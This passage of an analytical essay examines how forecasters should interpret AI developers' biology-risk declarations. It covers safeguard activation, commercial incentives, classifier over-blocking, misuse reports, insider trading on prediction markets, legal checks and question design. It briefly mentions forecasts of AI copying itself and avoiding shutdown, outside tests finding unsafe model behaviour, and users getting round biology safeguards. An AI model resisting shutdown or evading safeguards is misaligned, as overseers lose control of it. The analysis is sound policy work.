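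A declaration also comes early enough to be useful. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Anthropic had waited for that trial before adding safeguards, the model would have been in public use without them for those nine months, and the results would still not have settled whether it needed them.

The policies also promise precaution. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises OpenAI for rating the model High "even without definitive evidence of risk". A simple calculation supports her. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss L when a model is dangerous, they are worth activating whenever the chance of danger is above C/L. If the loss is 20 times the cost, that threshold is 5%. A company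 will be right to follow this rule even though it will raise many false alarms.

This is a strong defence of activating safeguards, but it also limits what forecasters can infer from that decision. A company that activates them at a 5% probability of danger reveals only that it puts the probability above 5%. The argument about private knowledge better supports treating a declaration as evidence of capability, especially when the company makes a plain determination. For Mythos 5.1, an outsider might reasonably start closer to the 75% in the example than to the 31%, although no published laboratory trial has yet tested such a determination.

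## The interests of those who make the declaration

A developer's private knowledge of its model is the best reason to take its declarations seriously, but the developer also sells that model. It has reasons both to announce a danger and to say as little as possible. A forecaster has to guess how strong these reasons are, because they affect how often a company raises a false alarm and how often it keeps quiet about a real danger.

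### Reasons to declare

The companies themselves cite precaution, which fits the fact that both prepared safeguards before their tests called for them.

A declaration also helps a company's reputation. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and Hindustan Times quotes it telling investors that it has a "different approach from that of a typical company". A warning about its own model fits that image. The warning can also work as publicity, because a model that could help make a weapon can presumably help make a medicine. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It gave this as a reason both to restrict the model and for medical researchers to want it.

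A wish to influence regulation is harder to prove. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for strict rules on AI, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times notes that some see this as an attempt to hold back open-weight models in favour of the closed models these companies sell. The suspicion is plausible, because open-weight developers could hardly comply with a law that required monitoring and blocking for any model above a biology threshold. Every declaration that a model has crossed such a threshold strengthens the case for such a law. But executives who sincerely feared biological attacks would ask for the same rules, and there is no public evidence that either company timed a biology declaration to influence legislation.

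Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's prospectus on thezvi, thinks the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. If he is right, this is evidence against the idea that companies exaggerate danger mainly to impress investors, since a prospectus would be an obvious place to do it.

### What a declaration costs

The disadvantages are better documented, especially for Fable 5. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. If a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but chose the broad block because refining the classifier first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The block was a precaution, but it also let the company start selling the model earlier.

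On 6 August Anthropic narrowed the block. Over several weeks it had rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly got through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked as often as the updated Fable 5, the share of the original blocks that remained was

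0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

or 9 in every 100. The two tests may have covered different mixes of requests, so this is only a rough figure. A reader could also count the August cut twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same 85% figure on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out, and was probably describing the earlier change.

Anthropic said in August that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (work with both beneficial and dangerous applications). It also says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If both claims are right, about 91 of every 100 original blocks were unnecessary, which gives an idea of how much a broad safeguard hinders ordinary users.

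But outsiders cannot confirm the claims from the number of blocks. If 1 in every 1,000 blocked requests was dangerous, the number of blocks could fall by 91% whether the new classifier caught all of those dangerous requests or none of them. Outsiders would need to know how often each version of the classifier misses harmful requests, which Anthropic did not report when it announced the August change.

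*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the blocks had become a running joke and that harmless requests had stopped some sessions partway through a task. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions. This is only one businessman's account, and a routing company presumably benefits when customers use several developers' models. Anthropic's own account is more convincing. It said in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", so the safeguards excluded some of the people most likely to pay for a model that is good at biology.

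A company that gives up these customers probably believes that the danger is real. Anthropic made its plain CB-1 finding for Claude Mythos 5.1 after months of complaints about the blocks on the model's predecessor, which makes the finding more credible than a statement that cost the company nothing. But Anthropic recovers some of the lost business by offering vetted life-science organisations a version with looser safeguards, so the cost is smaller than it first appears.

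Liability is another reason for silence. If someone used a model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could quote the developer's statement as evidence that it knew the model could help. A developer that hid the same test results might do worse in court, but only if the results came out. A warning may also attract government attention. The export control order of June 2026 apparently had nothing to do with biology, but Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for several weeks.

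Investors can also make a company reluctant to say publicly that its models are dangerous. Anthropic's outside shareholders will have little direct power, because the founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. But the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and that money would be harder to raise if investors became nervous.

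These pressures affect some declarations more than others. A company gives up fairly little by activating safeguards as a precaution if they already exist and it can keep selling the model. A plain determination exposes the company to more legal and political risk. Companies are therefore likely to make precautionary statements readily and determinations reluctantly, as they did in 2025.

A developer's wording may also depend on its audience. In August, when Anthropic was explaining the blocks to frustrated customers, it wrote that its assessments "show that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user. A month later, in a report on misuse, it wrote that the evidence on its current models was "no longer certain" and that it had restricted Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution". The two statements can be reconciled, because the second is specifically about help to sophisticated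 users. But only the first reads like a determination, so a resolver who accepted any official statement could reach a different answer depending on which one they found.

### Forecasters who expected silence

Some respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because such scores would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI found this view in many of the few dozen written explanations it read. The median forecast for the best published score was 62%, and the actual figure was 82%.

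Epoch AI thinks the same suspicion may explain a small part of the low forecast for a High rating on CBRN. It doubts this was the main reason, because OpenAI had the same incentive to under-report in the other risk areas, where forecasts were higher.

OpenAI reported higher ratings in all three areas that it kept, which counts against the most cynical view. The survey shows that respondents overestimated the companies' reluctance to report such ratings. It does not show that the companies reported everything, because published ratings leave out whatever a company chose to withhold.

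### A report based on evidence that only the developer saw

Developers also decide what the public learns about the use of their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Three concerned viruses (chikungunya, bird flu and the family that includes smallpox), and two concerned venoms or toxins. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of this kind.

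CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had "blocked" the scientists, which makes its safeguards sound more effective than they were. A classifier blocked the original chikungunya requests, but the bird flu researcher used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the model that Anthropic had kept under ASL-2 in 2025, for several weeks. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for the smallpox-family research in about an hour, and the venom and toxin projects went ahead "largely unimpeded" by the classifier.

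Anthropic banned accounts after it discovered the activity. In the venom and toxin cases, its stated reason was that the users had evaded its restrictions on where people may use Claude, not that their biological work was dangerous. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform the researchers were using regained access within days.

CBS News also made a mistake that could mislead a resolver when it wrote that, according to Anthropic, the cases "provide evidence of capability". In the report, Anthropic used that phrase about evaluations, not about the five cases. It estimated that Claude's help to the bird flu researcher was mainly clerical, and it wrote of the scientists in all five cases that it did "not assert that they intended harm". The report should therefore not settle a question about whether anyone had tried to build a biological weapon with AI, or whether a model had made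 one easier to build.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents independent biologists from examining the projects or hearing the scientists' side. The company also drew conclusions that suit its business. It argued that developers should offer advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for vetted users, and it already runs one.

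Other parts of the report are less convenient for Anthropic. The company admitted that its own model had written the grant application, and it argued for retaining customers' data, a practice many customers dislike. These parts make the report more than advertising, but the public still has to trust the company's choice of cases.

The number of cases a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. In one 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If there are 100 worrying projects a year and a developer improves its detection rate from 5% to 20%, it will report 20 cases instead of 5, although misuse has not increased. A developer that does no monitoring will report none. If a forecasting question counted these reports, the company that monitored most closely would appear to have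 the most dangerous models.

### Insiders who trade on the answer

A developer's employees learn of a rating before the public does, and they can profit from it on a prediction market. OpenAI has dismissed an employee for trading on inside information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not disclose the trades, so it is unclear whether any concerned safety.

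A case against a Google engineer is better documented. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026), US authorities charged him on 27 May with using Google's unpublished list of the year's most-searched people to place bets. They allege he risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million. An AI developer's employee could trade on a biology rating in the same way, because the company knows the rating before publishing it.

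Platforms have treated such trading very differently. Manifold has encouraged people to trade on what they know from work, because the purpose of a prediction market is to reveal hidden information. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi, two real-money markets, had also courted people with inside information.

The argument for allowing insiders to bet is partly right. If someone who had read OpenAI's draft system card had bet on a High rating in early July 2025, the price would have forecast the announcement better. But other people would have learned nothing new from the price about the model's ability to help a novice, and traders who keep losing to insiders will eventually leave.

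In March 2026 both real-money platforms announced new measures against insider trading. Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) quotes Polymarket's ban on trades that violate "a preexisting duty or obligation of trust or confidence", even if the trader got the information secondhand. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) adds that people who can influence an outcome may not bet on it. Together, these rules would cover a developer's staff, the executives who approve a rating, and outside testers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

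Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 for insider trades of about $4,000 on markets about his employer's videos, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Seward & Kissel reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 insider-trading investigations in a year. Enforcement is probably harder where people trade through cryptocurrency accounts. The Google engineer allegedly moved his profits through cryptocurrency to hide where they came from.

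The law is also less settled for government evaluators. Mondaq points out that classified information may not count as "property" under the US wire fraud statute, because it has no commercial value. An official who bet on a secret evaluation might therefore escape that charge, though prosecutors could still use other laws.

The problem is worse if the trader can also choose the outcome. Someone who buys 100,000 Yes shares at 30 cents pays $30,000 and receives $100,000 if the answer is Yes. Several of the ASL-3 markets depended on whether Anthropic asserted a capability or only declined to rule it out, so a person drafting a system card could decide such a market by changing a few words. No one is known to have done this with a biology rating, but a large real-money market would be more tempting than Manifold's. Exchanges could most simply prevent this by not listing questions that a handful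 of people can decide.

### Forecasts that affect the decision

A visible forecast can change the outcome even if nobody trades dishonestly. If a market gives a 90% chance of a High rating, a company's leaders may find it easier to announce one because people already expect it, or they may look harder for reasons to avoid it.

For illustration, suppose the true chance of a rating is 20% plus half of the published forecast. A forecast f is then accurate only if

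f = 0.2 + 0.5f

which gives f = 40%, twice the chance without any feedback. If the forecast discourages the company equally strongly, then f = 0.2 − 0.5f, which gives about 13%. In the first case, a trader who pushed the price up to 70% would raise the true chance to 55% and so help their own bet to succeed.

No one has shown that a market changed a biology rating, but organisations sometimes object to a visible forecast. In May 2023 a Manifold market anticipated the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Two people, one of them the market's creator, placed increasingly large bets on Yes. Some early bets of only about $3 visibly moved the price. Other users began to suspect inside information, and the center wanted the market deleted.

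### The legal and outside checks

Several laws now make it riskier to publish a false determination or withhold a true one:

| Check | If the developer publishes a false determination | If it withholds one |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation for a materially false or misleading statement, unless it was reasonable and in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation if the company omits a required disclosure or breaks its own framework |
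| EU AI Act, which developers can follow through a voluntary code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator | The same maximum for refusing information to the regulator |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The same maximums if the law requires disclosure |
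| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | An auditor may contradict the company | An auditor may find the missing evidence |
| US securities law | Lawsuits and penalties if the falsehood matters to investors | Liability for omitting an important fact from a prospectus; elsewhere, silence alone is usually legal |
| Outside evaluators | Public contradiction, if their agreement allows it | The same, but no fine |

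California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The maximum fine for a false statement is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes, based on thezvi's figure of $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum is 3% of the previous year's turnover, or about $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. It would be about $1 billion on the company's $35 billion in revenue for the year to September 2026.

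A regulator would still have to prove that the determination was false or misleading, which is difficult when the company wrote the threshold itself and the definition depends on a word such as "significantly". If a developer says that a model is below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", almost any later evidence will be compatible with that. It would be much easier to prove that a company had invented a test score or claimed to have safeguards that were not running, so the laws guard against false factual claims better than against misleading judgements about thresholds.

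Disclosure to a regulator may not help forecasters either. Developers that sign the EU code send their full risk reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but they can publish only a summary or, in some cases, nothing. A company could honestly tell European officials that a model had crossed a threshold, and a public question about it could still resolve No.

Audits make a false statement more likely to be discovered. If an auditor raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 50%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would rise from $50,000 to $500,000. That is still small, but the company would also be ten times as likely to suffer damage to its reputation, which would probably cost it far more than the fine.

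Securities law may be the strongest financial check on a company that sells shares to the public. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.14 trillion when it listed. A 1% fall would be $11.4 billion, although shareholders could recover only part of that. The duty to inform investors may already have had an effect, since Anthropic disclosed its determination on automated AI research in its prospectus. But lawyers also worry about overstatement, so the same duty encourages companies to hedge, and a hedged statement is hard to use to resolve a question that requires a plain assertion.

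Outside evaluators can examine the evidence before an accident or a lawsuit. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. They could see much of what only staff see now, but they depend on the company for access, and confidentiality terms may limit what they publish. If a company suppressed a biology finding, its own staff might be the first to reveal it. California's law bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the authorities.

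## Writing questions that depend less on one party's judgement

Laws and outside checks may discourage a developer from lying about a biology rating, but a resolver must still decide what to do with a truthful statement that is hedged, late, or about an abandoned threshold. A question writer can plan for most of these problems. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the aim is for everyone to understand "beforehand and afterward" which outcomes a question includes.

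Many questions about AI don't meet that standard. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, guessed in about 2024 that 33% of the AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to move his forecast by more than 10%. He thought it would be quite easy to halve those rates, but hard to get them down to 5%. The disputes over ASL-3 and the AI 2025 survey make his guesses believable.

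### Drafting rules and their costs

Question writers should specify exactly which statements count and give examples of statements that don't. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, it wrote that the model "has" them. A question about the date of the first CB-1 determination could resolve to either release unless the writer had specified whether "treat as" was enough. The drawback of a strict rule is that a developer may never use the required words, however dangerous its models become.

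A question should also cover only one event. FutureSearch's question on ASL-4 can be resolved by either a determination or an activation of safeguards. Two questions would have separated these events, but each would probably have attracted fewer forecasters.

The question writer should quote the threshold's text and give its date. Otherwise, if the developer has changed the definition, a resolver would not know which version to apply. Anthropic replaced its February 2026 definition of the novel-weapons threshold in May, the month before it released Mythos 5. It wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the February definition. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

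Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect and to record the changes, so a question writer can easily cite a version number. But the company will stop reporting on a definition after replacing it, and the resolver would then have to apply the old text without the company's help.

A successor clause deals with part of that problem. It could read: "If the developer replaces this threshold, the new one counts if a model that meets it would also meet the definition quoted here. The resolver will announce a decision within 30 days of the change." Under this clause, OpenAI's narrower 2025 definition of High would have replaced the old one in the AI 2025 survey. The time limit matters because a resolver who waits may learn which answer each choice would produce before deciding. The drawback of the clause is that a narrower successor can delay or prevent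 a Yes.

The criteria should specify whether a statement about the whole company counts. Counting it means the question can resolve Yes without revealing which model is dangerous, while excluding it leaves the question open after a formal determination, as happened with FutureSearch's question after Anthropic's prospectus. For a question about a particular model, it is better to exclude such statements and cover them in a separate question.

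The rule for N/A should depend on events unrelated to the answer. For example, a question could become N/A on the day a developer drops the biology category from its policy without replacing it. That cancellation should be final. Otherwise the question can resolve Yes or N/A but never No, as happened with the survey question on CBRN. However, a final cancellation discards the forecasts even if the developer restores the category a month later.

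Finally, the writer has to decide how the question resolves if the developer says nothing. It is better to resolve No only if the developer publishes an assessment that covers the threshold, and to record "no statement" if it doesn't publish one. Resolving No by default is simpler, but the result doesn't show whether the developer tested its model.

A resolver may have to wait months to learn what a developer thought at a question's deadline. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If the deadline is 31 December, a report published in late January might cover models only up to 30 December. The next report might not appear until late July, almost seven months after the deadline.

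### A panel that judges the evidence

These rules make a developer's statement easier to interpret, but the developer still decides what to state. One alternative is to have a named panel resolve the question. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, refers in many of its questions to a "resolution council", a group that would use its own judgement to settle questions with no other resolution source. An earlier project, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, recruited volunteers with technical expertise for the same purpose and kept a database of their verdicts.

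A council can settle questions about things that nobody tried. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had predicted that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman skill at the board game Othello by playing only against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, would very probably have been enough. But if nobody had built the Othello program, the question, read literally, would resolve No. The council's founders proposed asking experts whether such a program would have worked if someone had tried to build it.

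The same approach would suit biology, where laboratory trials are rare. A question could read: "If someone had run a large trial with the best models of December 2026, would novices have succeeded at least twice as often with AI as without it?" A council could answer this even if no developer had made a declaration.

Several judges may also be more reliable than one. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But judges who all rely on the same system card will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the panel is no better than one judge.

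Independent judges would be hard to find in this field, because the people who know most about testing AI models for biological risk have often tested them for the developers. A confidentiality agreement might also prevent a judge from using the best evidence. Resolving a question by council also takes work, and *AI safety forecasting questions* warns that some of its broader questions, such as how much labour AI has automated, might each need a small research project. The question writer should therefore name the judges or the rule for choosing them, require them to disclose their ties to developers, and say what happens if too few are willing to vote.

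### Asking how many experts will agree

A larger panel can vote without a hearing. The Forecasting Research Institute announced its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey in November 2025. More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer questions about AI over three years. In one question, they were given scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and forecast what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality.

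On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, but agreed to add that the chosen scenario was only the "best matching" one. By early December the Institute had rewritten the result as a prediction about how the panel would vote.

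The critics were right, and the difference can be large. Suppose a panel will vote in 2028 on whether a model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. One forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of strong evidence, which would persuade 90% of the panel, and a 40% chance of weak evidence, which would persuade 10%. The expected share is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%

Two forecasters can both predict that 58% of a panel will agree but give different probabilities that a majority will. One who is unsure of the share might give 60%, while one who is certain of a 58 to 42 split would give almost 100%. A question writer who wants a probability should ask, "What is the chance that at least half of the panel will agree?"

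Questions resolved by a vote can still be ambiguous. One critic thought that LEAP's slow scenario already described something close to human-level AI, while the report's author said that some people believed the world had already reached it. Biologists could disagree just as widely about "substantial help", so the ballot should specify a task and a success rate, and include a "not enough evidence" option.

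*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* provides some support for the general method. It reports that scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts identifies skilled forecasters almost as well as scoring them on real outcomes. This makes it a good way to choose forecasters, but doesn't show that a panel's vote will be correct. For example, forecasters overestimated the benefit of AI in the 2025 laboratory trial, and a vote among them beforehand would probably have made the same error. LEAP's panel would be an odd choice for this subject, because its expert groups consist of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists.

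### Pairing a declaration with a measurement

The best way to check a developer's declaration is to add a second question that resolves on a test run by someone else. Forecasters would estimate both the chance that the developer activates safeguards and the chance that a trial shows the model helps novices. If the first estimate were much higher than the second, it would show that forecasters expected the developer to take precautions without proof that the model helps novices.

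Over time, pairs like this could also replace the invented rates in the Bayesian example. Suppose developers release 40 models, and trials find a clear benefit for 10 of them. If the developers had activated safeguards for 9 of those 10 and for 15 of the other 30, their false-alarm rate would be 50%. The next time a developer activated safeguards, there would be a 9 in 24 chance, or about 38%, that a trial would find a clear benefit. Nobody is likely to run 40 laboratory trials soon, so most of the measurements would have to come from cheaper tests on a computer, which are weaker evidence of laboratory skill.

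Forecasters have already used an independent evaluator in this way for another danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. It reports that one of the questions most likely to narrow their disagreement by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

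Pfau welcomed the idea but found one of the criteria unclear. It required a system to resist being deactivated "in the wild", and he could not tell whether copying itself across several commercial cloud services would be enough, or whether the system would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. An independent evaluator therefore still needs a precise definition.

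A question about a measurement also has to specify which number will resolve it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discusses an estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research progress by a factor of 1.88. When the analysts refitted their model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. A question on whether the central estimate would reach 2 and a question on whether the analysis would rule out 2 would therefore both resolve No. Requiring statistical significance causes a similar problem in a laboratory trial as small as the one in 2025. Asking for the trial's central estimate and reporting its interval would lose less information.

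In a survey announced in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the risk of a biological catastrophe if AI achieved certain test results. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that the biology experts' median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched or beat a top team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory procedures.

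These conditional forecasts let a government decide in advance how seriously to take a result, whatever the developer says about it. But someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. *AI and Biological Risk* infers that o3's score is probably enough to match a top team. That seems plausible, but a team can pool its knowledge, so a comparison with individuals isn't enough to establish it.

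The exact percentages may also be unreliable, because people are bad at expressing very small risks. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. The fivefold increase in the biology study is probably more reliable than either of the two percentages behind it, if the wording affected both answers in the same way.

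### A question in three parts

A writer could combine these ideas in one question about a newly released model. The question would be about the lowest biological threshold, under the policy in force on the day of release, that the developer had not already determined an earlier model had crossed.

- **Part A (Yes or No):** Does the developer say in the model's first system card, or in a statement released with it, that it is applying that threshold's safeguards because the model has crossed it or because it cannot rule this out?
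- **Part B (four possible answers):** Does the developer say in those documents that the model has crossed the threshold, say that it has not, leave the matter undecided, or say nothing? "Likely crossed" and "treat as" count as undecided.
- **Part C (Yes or No):** Within 12 months of the release, does an outside body publish a finding, under its own name, that this model has the ability described in the threshold? For help to novices, this requires a laboratory comparison with people who had no AI, with a 95% interval that excludes no benefit. For help to experts, it requires a written conclusion from a body that tested the model or read the developer's unredacted evidence.

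If no system card appears within 90 days, Part A resolves No and Part B resolves "says nothing". Products built on the same underlying model count as one model. Statements about the whole company don't count. If the developer has no biological threshold on the day of release, Parts A, B and C are all N/A.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | CBRN-3 | High | CB-2 |
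| A: safeguards activated | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: developer's judgement | Undecided | Undecided | Has not crossed |
| C: outside finding | No | No | Open until 9 November 2027 |

For Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the first two answers are simple, because both companies acted as a precaution. A forecaster who had expected this could have given 85% to Part A for Opus 4 and 10% to "has crossed" in Part B, and scored well on both. In the Manifold markets, that forecaster would have had to guess which of the two events the creator meant.

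Part A is harder to resolve for Mythos 5.2, but the answer is No without a statement that connects Anthropic's current safeguards to CB-2. Fable 5.2, the version for the general public, already blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, so a resolver might think that the planned CB-2 safeguards were in place. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains the current safeguards only as a guard "against misuse" that lets Anthropic offer the model to everyone.

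Part C resolves No for Opus 4 because the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit and did not separate Opus 4 from the other models. Deloitte's findings don't qualify because Anthropic published them and the work behind them had no control group. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the outside testers' results in its own system card, and no outside body is known to have published a qualifying trial of the model.

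Part C remains open for Mythos 5.2 because the outside results cited here are not findings about biology. Help Net Security mentions the outside tests before the model's release in connection with its unsafe behaviour, and the METR conclusions that Mowshowitz quotes are about AI research.

Other kinds of outside review would not be enough. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, but did not evaluate the models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assessed Anthropic's CB-2 decision using only public evidence. Anthropic also plans a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

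A reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Reports could qualify. Under Anthropic's policy, these reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, must have no financial interest in the company, and can publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic guarantees a full review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger a full review, so Part C might resolve No because no outside reviewer had been asked to assess the model.

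### What the resolver still has to judge

Parts A and B still depend on what the developer chooses to say. The criteria reduce arguments about what its statements mean, but they can't make the developer publish a judgement or ensure that the judgement is sound. The resolver also has to classify new kinds of hedged wording. If a company wrote that a model "appears to have" a dangerous ability, the examples in Part B would suggest "undecided", but another resolver might reasonably treat the statement as a determination.

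Independence is also a matter of degree. Participants in the 2025 trial could use Opus 4 with its safety classifiers switched off, which presumably required Anthropic's cooperation. Rejecting the trial for that reason would be too strict, since almost any serious test of a closed model's full abilities needs similar help. A rule against financial ties is easier to apply, but it would not exclude an evaluator who depends on the company for access to its next model.

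The largest remaining judgement is the question writer's choice of test. Part C requires laboratory work and a result for one model. If it had accepted problems solved on a computer and results for a group of models, Opus 4 would probably have received a Yes, because AI clearly helped novices in the computer-based trial. There is good reason to require laboratory work, since it is closer to what the novice thresholds describe. But a writer more worried about missing a dangerous model than about a false alarm could reasonably choose the computer-based test.
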